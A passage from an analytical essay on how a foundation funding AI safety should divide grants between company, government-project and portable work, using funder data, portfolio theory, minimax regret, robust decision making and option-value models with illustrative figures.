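The last reason is learning. A small clearance pilot would show the foundation how long vetting takes and how many good researchers will put up with it, which is hard to learn from the outside. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a very rough rule of thumb, that a community should spend 5 to 30 percent of its resources on gaining information, including research and trials of new approaches. The information is worth less if nobody would act on it. Learning is therefore a reason to fund a pilot that answers a specific question, but a poor reason to give state-project work a permanent quarter of the budget.

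### The relevant portfolio is everyone's

*The one charity theorem*, a short informal proof, shows why most of this doesn't apply to small donors. Any smooth curve is nearly a straight line over a small enough range, so a donor whose gift is small compared with what the recipients already have gets nearly constant returns. That donor should give everything to whichever recipient would do the most with it, or to their best guess if they are unsure which one that is. The proof fails if a project needs a fixed sum to work at all, or if the recipients are so small that the gift uses up their best opportunities. Snowden likewise finds that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grantmaking institutions.

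Someone still has to make sure the field as a whole isn't betting everything on companies staying in charge. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?* accepts that the world should try many approaches, but concludes that a donor should judge each charity partly by what it adds to that worldwide spread and then give to one. Buchak similarly concludes that if everyone else is backing one charity, a cautious donor should give everything to the other, as a hedge on "our" bet. 80,000 Hours suggests listing the opportunities good enough for the community to fund, working out the ideal division among them, and then doing whatever moves the actual division closest to the ideal.

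Suppose the field already spends 60 units on company work, 5 on state-project work and 35 on portable work, and the foundation has 5 more. With square-root returns and *p* = 0.4, the next unit would add about 0.4 points in company work, 0.6 in portable work and 1.3 in state-project work. If the foundation split its 5 units in the ideal proportions, they would add 3.7 points. If it gave them all to state-project work, they would add 5.6, about 50% more. The clearance team had the lowest expected value of the foundation's three proposals, but it is still the best grant in this case because so few others are paying for that kind of work. It remains the best grant until the field's total for state-project work reaches about 22 units.

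Gap-filling goes wrong when several funders see the same gap and all move to fill it. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* gives this as a reason for donors to coordinate. A correspondent quoted in *Diversity In Giving* (2011) wondered whether donors who think alike should diversify or add a random element to their choices. In a field this small, telling the other funders what you plan to do seems a better answer. 80,000 Hours adds that other donors respond to what you do. The foundation may fill a gap that a larger funder would soon have filled, which mostly frees the larger funder's money for something else. That may be worth doing, but its value depends on how the larger funder then uses the money.

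### Who funds and does the work now

To find funding gaps, a funder needs to know what others are funding. The best public source on this funding is Manifund's bulletin, updated in November 2026, though many of its figures are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Technical safety, policy and fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Resilience to biological and cyber threats, model safety, young people |
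| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Advice to major donors, and its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Safety capacity in Asia and Europe, international cooperation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Wide range, including limits on AI and off-switches |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Whatever its panel of evaluators recommends |
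| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic research |

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and together with the OpenAI Foundation it accounts for two-thirds. The funders are also less independent than the list suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main backers, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone Commons' first round. In July, Manifund observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. If they share a blind spot about governments, a small funder from outside the group could be unusually useful.

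It is harder to see what the money buys. Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. Its recent grants also include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. All three grants look mostly portable. The OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of its AI resilience grants by November 1. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, which totaled about $34 million, went to AI, but it doesn't show which regime they suit.

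The most useful count of people is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which estimates about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical safety and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. Technical staff had grown by about 21 percent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 percent. Interpretability and the safety of language models were among the largest technical categories. The estimates draw on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published work and a good deal of intuition. One commenter noted that later revisions had always raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested the count might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. Others thought it missed people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Even so, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thought the people who focus on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

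Gaps in safety research can close quickly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback accounted for 39 percent and interpretability for 24 percent. It found no papers on safety among interacting AI systems, and none on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. It advised other funders to support different work rather than duplicate what the companies were doing. By 2026, Redwood, a pioneer of research on control, had its $70 million, and Google DeepMind had joined Schmidt Sciences and others in offering up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. Someone who used the 2024 findings to choose a grant today would be funding work that others have been supporting for two years.

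None of these sources breaks down money or people by company, state-project and portable work, so nobody can say with confidence how far the field's current division is from the ideal. The priorities in Manifund's bulletin include verification, international agreements and the concentration of power, but not staff or safety rules for a government AI project. That is only weak evidence of a gap in state-project work, because some of Coefficient Giving's policy grants may well cover such staff and rules. A few phone calls to the largest funders would provide better evidence.

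Future funding may also depend on whether companies or states lead development. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models two new sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. In the base case, which is a scenario and not a forecast, annual funding from these sources rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion. Both sources depend on the value of private AI companies. A government that took control of those companies could destroy much of that value, leaving the field short of money when it most needed people to work with the state project. This is a reason to fund some state-project work while the companies are still valuable.

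### Mistakes in building a portfolio

Funding many projects does little to diversify a budget if the projects tend to fail together. Markowitz gave the example of a portfolio of sixty railway securities. It is less diversified than a portfolio of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mines and factories, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly at the same time. A foundation that pays ten teams to advise ten AI companies is poorly diversified in the same way. If ten equally risky projects have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, dividing the money equally among them still leaves 82 percent of the variance of a single project.

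Teams can share weaknesses that are less obvious than dependence on the same regime. The clearance team and the methods team both need a state project's leaders to listen to them, so the foundation's hedge and its safest grant could fail together. Teams may also depend on the same company for access to models, or on the same donor for next year's salaries.

A portfolio can be balanced even if every team in it is wholly committed to one regime, so funders don't have to hedge within every grant, though some try to. If the foundation asked the company-policy team to spend a quarter of its time getting security clearances and another quarter writing general guidance, the team would probably end up mediocre at all three. 80,000 Hours argues that people who coordinate should specialize more than they would alone. Coefficient Giving does something like this with timelines. One of its teams plans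 for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others hedge across different dates.

Dividing a budget by the formula can leave a project with too little money to start. If the foundation has $1 million, the formula gives state-project work about $257,000. If a clearance team needs at least $500,000 (an invented figure) to hire anyone suitable, that money buys nothing. The square-root formula misses this because it assumes the first dollar does the most good. Small grants can work for other purposes. According to Manifund, BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also makes grants, pays up to $20,000 for quick projects and $20,000 to $200,000 to get a new one started. For a whole team, the foundation should find a partner to cover the rest, pay for a pilot designed to be small, or leave state-project work to a funder who can afford it and spend the $257,000 on the methods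 team.

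## Choosing when the odds cannot be trusted

The foundation's calculations so far assumed a 40 percent chance of a state-led regime, but nobody there has much confidence in that number. A small error hardly matters, because the two best kinds of work have almost equal expected value near the probabilities where the best choice changes. But a large error can lead the foundation to fund much less valuable work. Suppose it trusts Metaculus's 23 percent and funds only company work, when a better-informed forecaster would have said 60 percent. At 60 percent, company work has an expected value of 5.2 illustrative points per unit of money, compared with 8 for state-project work.

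News that changes *p* can also change the payoffs. If the president starts talking about merging the AI labs to beat China, a government takeover becomes more likely, but the project's leaders would probably have less patience for safety specialists than assumed in the payoff table. A foundation that updated only *p* would spend too much on the clearance team.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a case in which the answer depended on one assumed number. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. Two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found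 that almost any other assumption about those payments reversed the conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss a scale of increasing uncertainty. At the first level below certainty, probabilities describe the situation well. At the next, people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is, and further along they can't even construct sensible scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level for cases where people can give a range of probabilities but not a single figure. The foundation is probably at this added level, because it has ranges such as the IAPS study's 11 to 61 percent and no good reason to pick one figure within them.

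One response is to choose a single set of odds anyway. In the working-paper version of the article, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) cite the philosopher John Broome, who recommends making the best guesses one can and maximizing expected value. They worry that the plan that looks best on those guesses may be terrible on other odds that the evidence doesn't rule out.

### Maximin, satisficing and minimax regret

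Some decision rules use the payoffs but not the odds. Under *maximin*, the foundation picks the option whose worst result is best.

*Satisficing* means choosing an option that is good enough. *Robust satisficing* means choosing one whose results are good enough across a wide range of futures, so the foundation first has to say what counts as good enough.

Under *minimax regret*, the foundation calculates each option's regret in each regime, which is how far its value falls short of the best option's, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. For example, if a state leads development, the best option is worth 12 and company work is worth 2, so company work's regret is 12 − 2 = 10.

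| Illustrative figures | Payoff, private-led | Payoff, state-led | Worst payoff | Regret, private-led | Regret, state-led | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company work | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| State-project work | 2 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Portable work | 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Portable work is the best choice under maximin and minimax regret, and also under robust satisficing if the threshold is 6 points. If the foundation raises the threshold to 8, each kind of work meets it in exactly one regime, so robust satisficing ranks them equally.

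Maximin ignores a lot of information. If company work scored 1,000 points instead of 10 when companies lead, a foundation using maximin would still reject it, because it would still score only 2 when a state leads. Minimax regret counts that lost opportunity, which makes it more suitable for a funder who has to answer for missed chances as well as failures.

### A robust portfolio can contain fragile projects

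A foundation that can divide its money should also apply the rules to mixes of work. Maximin then leads to the hedge from the previous section, about 91 percent portable work and 9 percent state-project work.

Minimax regret leads to a larger hedge. Let *m* be the share for portable work, with the rest going to state-project work. If companies lead, the mix yields 2 + 6*m*, so its regret is 8 − 6*m*. If a state leads, it yields 12 − 5*m*, so its regret is 5*m*. Moving money into portable work lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. They are equal at *m* = 8/11, or about 73 percent portable and 27 percent state-project work, where the largest regret is 3.64. Adding company work to the mix would raise the largest regret.

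If *p* really is 0.4, the hedged mix has an expected value of 7.16 points, which is 0.44 less than portable work alone.

Even with no portable work, a mix of 44 percent company work and 56 percent state-project work has a smaller largest regret than portable work alone, 4.44 compared with 5. The two kinds of work do badly in different regimes, so the foundation shouldn't reject a project just because it would be nearly useless in one of them.

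But that result is a poor reason to choose the 44/56 mix. A foundation maximizing expected value would prefer the mix to portable work only if *p* were above about 0.81.

Diminishing returns make the choice of rule less important. With the square-root returns from the previous section and 100 units to spend, the minimax-regret division is about 26 percent company work, 34 percent state-project work and 40 percent portable work. Its largest regret is about 16 points, compared with 19 for an equal three-way split and 23 for the division that was best at *p* = 0.4. The share for portable work is about two-fifths whether or not the foundation trusts *p* = 0.4, but the share for state-project work is eight percentage points higher when the foundation does not.

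### Robust decision making, step by step

Two regimes and three kinds of work fit in a small table, but real decisions involve more uncertainties than anyone can tabulate by hand. Robust decision making (RDM) is a way to search through them. Analysts using RDM start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails, whereas they would usually predict the future first and then look for the best plan. Lempert and colleagues describe this as running the analysis backward.

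Their main example is a water agency in a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to meet demand with much more groundwater and recycled water, without considering climate change. RAND helped it test the plan two years later.

The work began with *framing*, in which managers, constituents and analysts agreed on the goals, the available choices, the main uncertainties and what would count as failure. They decided that the plan failed if its total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate.

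Next the analysts *generated futures* by running a computer model of the water system on 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, and the agency's ability to carry out its plan. The plan failed in 120 of them.

Then they looked for what the failures had in common. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only when they occurred together: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, a drop of at least 3 percent in the share of that water reaching the aquifers, and unexpectedly severe effects of climate change on imported water. The agency could now debate this combination instead of the climate in general.

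The last step was to *revise the plan and compare the trade-offs*. Making the same plan adaptive, with regular checks and corrections, cut the failures to about 30. Carrying out every improvement would have eliminated nearly all of them, but that was harder. The agency chose an adaptive plan that recycled more water and stored more from wet years. This plan failed in 25 cases, and even constituents who doubted climate change supported it.

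A revised plan can have new weaknesses, so analysts repeat the steps. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies in which analysts used 1,611 futures to represent a much larger set of possibilities. The analysts then searched the full set for counterexamples to their recommendation.

### Testing the foundation's plan

The foundation can do a small version of this on paper. It sets a minimum of 6 points per unit and compares portable work alone with the 73/27 mix. It then varies who leads, whether the people in charge listen to safety staff, and how much time there is before a takeover.

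The foundation sets payoffs at the high ends of the illustrative ranges when the people in charge listen and at the low ends when they don't. A takeover counts as early if it happens before the clearance team has passed vetting. The foundation also assumes, for illustration, that an unvetted team is worth nothing to a state project.

| Illustrative future | Portable work alone | 73/27 mix | Best single kind of work |
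|---|---|---|---|
| Companies lead and listen | 10 | 8.1 | Company, 13 |
| Companies lead and don't listen | 6 | 4.6 | Company, 7 |
| Late takeover, project listens | 11 | 13.5 | State-project, 20 |
| Late takeover, project doesn't listen | 3 | 3.3 | State-project, 4 |
| Early takeover, project listens | 11 | 8.0 | Portable, 11 |
| Early takeover, project doesn't listen | 3 | 2.2 | Portable, 3 |

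The rules now give different answers. Minimax regret leads to the mix, whose largest regret is 6.5, compared with 9 for portable work alone. Satisficing leads to portable work alone because it meets the bar in four futures, while the mix does so in only three.

Portable work falls below the bar only when a state project ignores safety staff. A takeover alone doesn't harm the plan, which yields 11 points if the project listens to them. Dividing the budget differently can't fix the case where it doesn't listen, because no kind of work then yields more than 4 points. The foundation therefore has to go back to the framing step and look for a new option, such as paying the methods team to make the monitor so cheap and simple that a hurried engineer with no interest in safety would still switch it on.

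A second weakness of the mix is that its state-project share is wasted if the takeover comes early. Recruiting specialists who already hold clearances would help, although there are fewer of them.

The foundation can also treat each value of *p* as a separate future, using the IAPS interval of 11 to 61 percent as a rough guide if it won't choose a single figure. With the middle payoffs, portable work alone is at most 1.23 points below the best expected value at any *p* in that range, while the 73/27 mix can be 2.54 points below it. The mix whose largest shortfall is smallest, at 1.05 points, is 85 percent portable and 15 percent *company* work.

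The direction of the hedge depends on how much the foundation distrusts the odds. If it rejects all odds, it has to guard against the possibility that a state takeover is certain, so it adds state-project work. If it accepts even a very wide interval, the larger danger is that companies stay in charge, so it adds company work. A foundation that has read the forecasts probably knows enough to rule out the extremes, which makes the 27 percent hedge look too large.

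### Minimax regret in a model of safety computing power

Gan's model is the closest worked application of minimax regret in AI safety. It covers one AI company during the 18 months between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts. The company initially gives half of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. If those shares never changed, the chance of a catastrophe would be 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

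A regulator can change the shares within two limits. In the baseline case, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, and no new level of capability can arrive more than a year late. The regulator must fix the shares before learning how safety research works.

Gan considers 13 possibilities, which the paper calls technologies. They differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growing computing power, whether it also speeds up capability research, and whether the danger continues after the 18 months. For each technology, Gan finds the lowest chance of catastrophe that a fully informed regulator could reach with fixed shares. A rule's regret is how many percentage points higher the chance of catastrophe is when the uninformed regulator follows that rule. Gan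 picks the rule whose largest regret across the 13 technologies is smallest.

Among the ten technologies where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, not knowing which one is true adds at most 0.15 points to the risk. More productive safety research lowers the risk under every rule but hardly changes which rule is best. The set of affordable rules doesn't change.

The other three technologies include a spillover, in which each unit of safety computing advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. Extra safety work then takes less away from customers, because it brings better models sooner, and an informed regulator would choose more of it. The largest regret rises to 5.90 points under *full redeployment*, Gan's term for the case where customers can immediately use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end. Knowing in advance whether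 there is a spillover would remove that regret, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

The chosen rule has low regret but still carries high risk. It gives safety 14.5 percent of the computing power and leaves a 58 percent chance of catastrophe in the baseline technology, or over 99 percent if the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months. Gan also measures regret only against other fixed shares. When the regulator knows the technology, doing more of the safety work early on lowers the risk to 51 percent, compared with just under 58 percent for the best fixed shares.

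In this model, one company does the work and one regulator sets the rule throughout, so the numbers don't measure what the foundation would lose by not knowing who will lead. Gan's reasoning is still useful to the foundation. Not knowing who will lead does little harm when every possibility leads to roughly the same choice, but the foundation isn't in that position, because its best and worst kinds of work swap places when a government takes over.

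### An option nobody funds can change the choice

Awkwardly, adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones. Suppose a fourth team offers to train a complete safety department that could move into a state project as a unit. On the same illustrative scale, the offer would be worth 0 points if companies lead and 20 if a state does.

The best possible result under a state is now 20 instead of 12, so the regrets change. The largest regret is 18 for company work, 13 for portable work, 10 for the new team and 8 for state-project work. A foundation that has to pick one would switch from portable to state-project work, even though it wouldn't fund the new team and nothing about the two older options has changed.

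The result is less strange if the foundation can split its budget. The best split is then about 48 percent for portable work and 52 percent for the new team, with a largest regret of 6.19, so the new option changes the budget by receiving part of it. The problem is worse for researchers choosing a job and for funders with only enough senior people for one team, because they have to pick a single option.

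Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to a spoiler in an election, a candidate who loses but changes who wins. They think spoilers are a serious problem in long-term policy because people can divide options up almost however they like. For instance, one clearance team could be listed as three. They recommend judging options against a fixed bar instead of by regret. With a bar of 6 points in both regimes, portable work is the only option that passes, both before and after the fourth team is added.

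RAND's developers defended the use of regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give that less weight, and they argue that if runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable, it would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it. The foundation's test can likewise give a good score to a plan that ends in disaster. When a state project ignores safety staff, portable work has a regret of only 1 or 0, because nothing else would have done much better. A funder trying to prevent disasters should still count the plan as a failure.

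### Is good enough a good rule?

One problem with a fixed bar is that it can admit an option that another option beats in every future. The 56/44 mix of company and state-project work from the previous section yields 6.44 in either regime, so it passes a bar of 6, although portable work is better in both. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that passing the bar could be necessary but not sufficient. The foundation would first discard options that fail the bar, then any that another option beats in every future, and choose among the rest on other grounds.

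Mogensen and Thorstad use another comparison to voting to defend settling for a good enough option rather than looking for the one that is best in the most futures. They treat each set of odds that the evidence allows as a voter. Starr's domain criterion, an older rule, gives each voter one vote for its favorite option. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable candidate.

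Which of the three kinds of work wins depends on the voting rule. Suppose every value of *p* from 0 to 1 has one vote. In a choice between portable and state-project work, portable work wins with 55 percent. If company work is added, it takes votes only from portable work, and state-project work wins with 45 percent because company work (29 percent) and portable work (26 percent) split the rest. Under approval voting with a bar of 6 expected points, portable work wins with approval from every value of *p*, compared with 60 percent for state-project work and 50 percent for company work.

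The result depends heavily on the bar, however. At 8 points, portable work loses almost all its support and state-project work wins with 40 percent. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RDM literature on how small a regret must be to count as small, so decision-makers presumably set their own bar. They also concede that beating the one-vote rule isn't enough, since other voting methods need no bar and might be better than both. They consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing, and they call for more work on the rule without endorsing it.

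### Where the odds come back in

Choosing which futures to include is partly a judgment about what is likely, even though these rules are supposed to work without probabilities. Four of the six futures in the foundation's test involve a takeover, so counting how many futures a plan passes gives a state-led regime the weight it would have at *p* = 2/3. Splitting "companies lead and listen" into three versions would reduce that weight without any new evidence.

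Minimax regret depends on which futures are listed, though not on how many. It can also imply particular odds. A foundation maximizing expected value would be willing to hold the 73/27 mix only at *p* = 6/11, or about 0.545, where portable and state-project work have equal expected value. A foundation that chooses the mix is therefore acting as if a takeover were more likely than the IAPS policy experts thought.

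Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar objection to robust satisficing. Anyone who says that a plan does well on *most* of the possible odds has to measure how many there are, and that measure looks like a probability. If every value of *p* counts equally, the average is 0.5, which gives the foundation a single *p* again.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the measure would be a probability only if exactly one value of *p* were correct and the foundation didn't know which. Perhaps no value is correct, because the evidence supports only a vague opinion. In that case, the measure would only reflect how much of that opinion favors a plan. They aren't sure this will persuade people, partly because RDM's developers often write as if there were a true but unknown probability. The reply also doesn't help someone who counts futures instead of odds, since exactly one of the futures will happen.

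A more practical reply is to choose the futures carefully. A commenter on *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an introduction to these methods for policy researchers, objected that the choice of plausible scenarios was arbitrary. The author agreed but pointed to research on selecting scenarios, and thought its methods, combined with some judgment, were better than hand-waving. The foundation could ask someone who expects companies to stay in charge and someone who expects a government takeover to write the list of futures together.

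*General-purpose institutional decision-making heuristics* defends the methods differently, as rules of thumb that suit institutions facing many kinds of decisions. A rule of thumb can rest on an imperfect theory as long as it works, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM is too young to have a track record on decisions whose effects take decades to appear. The water agency's plan did better in the model, which is weaker evidence than doing better during an actual drought.

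The objections about hidden odds apply mostly to using RDM to choose the best option. Its developers often describe it more modestly, as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs that people can then think about. The foundation doesn't need to weigh its six futures to learn that portable work fails when the people running a state project won't listen, and it can start on that problem while its staff still disagree about *p*.

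## Whether to wait before committing

The foundation could hold back some of its budget until it knows whether companies or states will lead AI development, then fund the work that suits that outcome. Waiting makes sense if the foundation expects to learn something that would change its choice, if it couldn't easily undo a choice made now, and if what it learns is worth more than what it loses by delaying. Economists worked out this trade-off for forests, canals and factories, but only part of their work applies to grants.

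### Quasi-option value

The owner of a forest can irreversibly clear it for farmland this year, or leave it standing and decide again later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out a benefit of waiting. This benefit, called *quasi-option value*, is the average gain from putting off an irreversible decision until better information arrives.

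The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a landowner deciding whether to clear a forest for farmland. The owner knows what the farmland would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it may or may not contain valuable genetic information. If the owner waits to find out, clearing the forest yields 140, while keeping it yields a total of 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. The owner would therefore keep a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one. An owner who had promised at the start to preserve the forest forever would get only 60 if it turned out to be ordinary, and one who had cleared it immediately would have missed the 320 if it turned out to be valuable.

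In general, the gain from waiting is the expected value of choosing after the uncertainty is resolved, minus the expected value of the best choice made now. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this as E[max] − max E and proves that it can't be negative. Someone who has waited can still pick whatever looked best at the start, so free information can't lower the expected result. The gain doesn't depend on risk aversion, so even a foundation that only maximizes expected value should take it into account.

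Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some of the standard conclusions need changing if the owner can clear part of the forest. This applies to the foundation, which can fund some of the work now and decide on the rest later.

A grant is mostly irreversible because the foundation can't recover a salary it has paid or the two years a specialist has spent on vetting. Paying in installments can make a grant partly reversible, but a team that might lose its funding after a year will find it harder to hire.

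Waiting helps only if something will be learned in the meantime, and it can do permanent damage. In the OECD's example, a government that delays cutting emissions avoids spending on equipment it may not need, but the planet keeps warming. Safety work has the same problem, since a year without research is as hard to recover as money spent on a bad grant.

Evidence on the size of quasi-option value is thin. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to learn more accounted for over three-quarters of what people would pay for cleaner water. The Costa Rican result suggests that the foundation may gain more from improving its estimates of each team's value than from refining its timing.

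### The investment threshold

Companies face the same decision when they build factories. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. From next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10 percent interest rate, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected gain of $300. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain is $386 in today's money. The company should wait because, although it loses a year of sales, it avoids being stuck with a factory whose widgets sell for only $50. It should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642, or if the chance of a price rise is above 88 percent.

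Real prices keep moving, so a company rarely gets all its information on one date. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, asked how much a project must be worth before a company should stop waiting, if the project's value goes up and down at random. The answer is a threshold:

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

Here *I* is the cost of the project and V* is the value at which the company should invest. In Pindyck's notation, β is

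β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

where *r* is the interest rate, δ is the yearly cost of delay as a share of the project's value, and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly changes in that value. The larger β is, the closer the threshold is to the cost.

Suppose the interest rate and the cost of delay are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent. Then (r − δ)/σ² is zero, so β = 0.5 + √(0.25 + 2) = 2, and the project must be worth twice its cost. If the cost of delay is 40 percent instead, β is about 19.1 and the project needs to be worth only about 1.06 times its cost. The table shows the required ratio of value to cost at an interest rate of 4 percent.

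| Yearly cost of delay | 20% volatility | 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| 40% | 1.06 | 1.22 |

When an organization would lose a lot by waiting, it can nearly return to the simple rule of funding anything worth more than it costs. A company that waits usually loses income or gives competitors time to arrive. The foundation mostly risks getting results too late to affect the systems they were meant for. If it thinks its work loses two-fifths of its usefulness with each year of delay, it shouldn't require the work to be worth much more than it costs before starting.

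Greater uncertainty makes an opportunity more valuable but makes committing to it less attractive. Pindyck uses this to explain what oil companies did in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore drilling rights but spent less on developing oil fields. The equivalent for the foundation would be to pay readily for the ability to fund state-project work later, but be slow to fund a full clearance team.

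### What knowing the regime would be worth

Suppose the foundation could put off its whole decision until it was certain who would lead. At *p* = 0.4, there is a 0.6 chance that it would fund company work, worth 10 illustrative points per unit, and a 0.4 chance that it would fund state-project work, worth 12. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8. If the foundation acts now, its best choice is portable work, worth 7.6.

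Knowing the regime is therefore worth up to 3.2 points per unit. Since 7.6 is about 70 percent of 10.8, waiting is better than committing now only if the delay destroys less than about 30 percent of the work's value. This is the most favorable case for waiting, because it assumes the regime becomes known for certain, and real signals are seldom that clear.

Waiting is less attractive when the foundation is already fairly sure of the answer. All the values in this table are illustrative.

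| Chance of a state-led regime | Best choice now | Value after learning the regime | Largest loss from delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Company, 9.2 | 10.2 | 10% |
| 0.23 | Company, 8.2 | 10.5 | 22% |
| 0.4 | Portable, 7.6 | 10.8 | 30% |
| 0.6 | State-project, 8.0 | 11.2 | 29% |
| 0.9 | State-project, 11.0 | 11.8 | 7% |

Diminishing returns make the case for waiting much weaker still. With the square-root returns used earlier and 100 units to spend, the best division at *p* = 0.4 yields 118.3 points if the foundation acts now. If it learns the regime first, it can expect 133.9. The information is worth less because a foundation that splits its budget already has some money in the right place whoever leads. Waiting is then better only if delay destroys less than about 12 percent of the value.

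These percentages translate into time once the foundation has a view of how fast its work loses value.

| Value lost per year of delay | Longest worthwhile wait, constant returns | Longest worthwhile wait, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 months | 14 months |
| 20% | 19 months | 7 months |
| 40% | 8 months | 3 months |

On these figures, a large foundation seems to have little reason to hold back its whole budget. It would have to be confident that the regime would become clear within months, but the United States may stay in the middle of the range for years.

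### A staged option

The foundation can also go ahead with most of the work while keeping its choice open. If we set company work aside for now and suppose the foundation has 100 units, it could spend 50 on portable work and 5 on readiness for a state project now, then allocate the other 45 once it knows whether companies or states will lead.

To prepare, the foundation could pay two people to learn how vetting works, keep a list of specialists willing to go through it, and find out which officials would hire them. We assume that state-project work started after a takeover is worth 12 points per unit if the foundation has prepared and 6 if it hasn't, because an unprepared foundation would spend the first months finding candidates while the project hired other people.

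If companies stay in charge, the 45 units go to portable work, so all 95 units earn 8 points each, for a total of 760. If a government takes over, the first 50 units earn 7 each and the other 45 earn 12, for a total of 890. At *p* = 0.4 the expected total is 0.6 × 760 + 0.4 × 890 = 812, compared with 760 for putting everything into portable work now.

| Illustrative plan | Companies lead | A government leads | Expected total at *p* = 0.4 |
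|---|---|---|---|
| 100 portable now | 800 | 700 | 760 |
| 50 portable and 5 readiness now, 45 later | 760 | 890 | 812 |
| 50 portable now, 50 later, no readiness | 800 | 700 | 760 |
| 55 portable and 45 state-project now | 530 | 925 | 688 |

The third plan shows that a reserve adds nothing without spending on readiness. State-project work would then be worth 6 and portable work 7, so the foundation would put the reserve into portable work even after a takeover. Spending five units on readiness makes it worthwhile to switch the reserve to state-project work after a takeover. This spending loses 40 points if companies stay in charge and gains 190 if a government takes over, so it raises the expected total when *p* is above 40/230, or about 17 percent. That threshold is below the Metaculus forecast of 23 percent and well below the level of about 55 percent at which the foundation would make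 state-project work its first choice today.

The result depends heavily on the effect of readiness. If readiness raised the value of state-project work only from 6 to 9, the plan would yield 758 and the foundation should drop it. The result also assumes that the 45 units lose no value while they wait. At *p* = 0.4, the plan still beats all-portable spending if delay destroys up to 12 percent of their value. If delay destroys more, the foundation should keep a smaller reserve or lend the money to portable projects on short contracts it can choose not to renew.

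For a foundation with $20 million, five units is $1 million, which would pay for a small team for a few years. For a foundation with $1 million, it is $50,000, which might pay for one person for a few months. A small foundation would do better to share the cost with other funders, since they could all use the same list of specialists.

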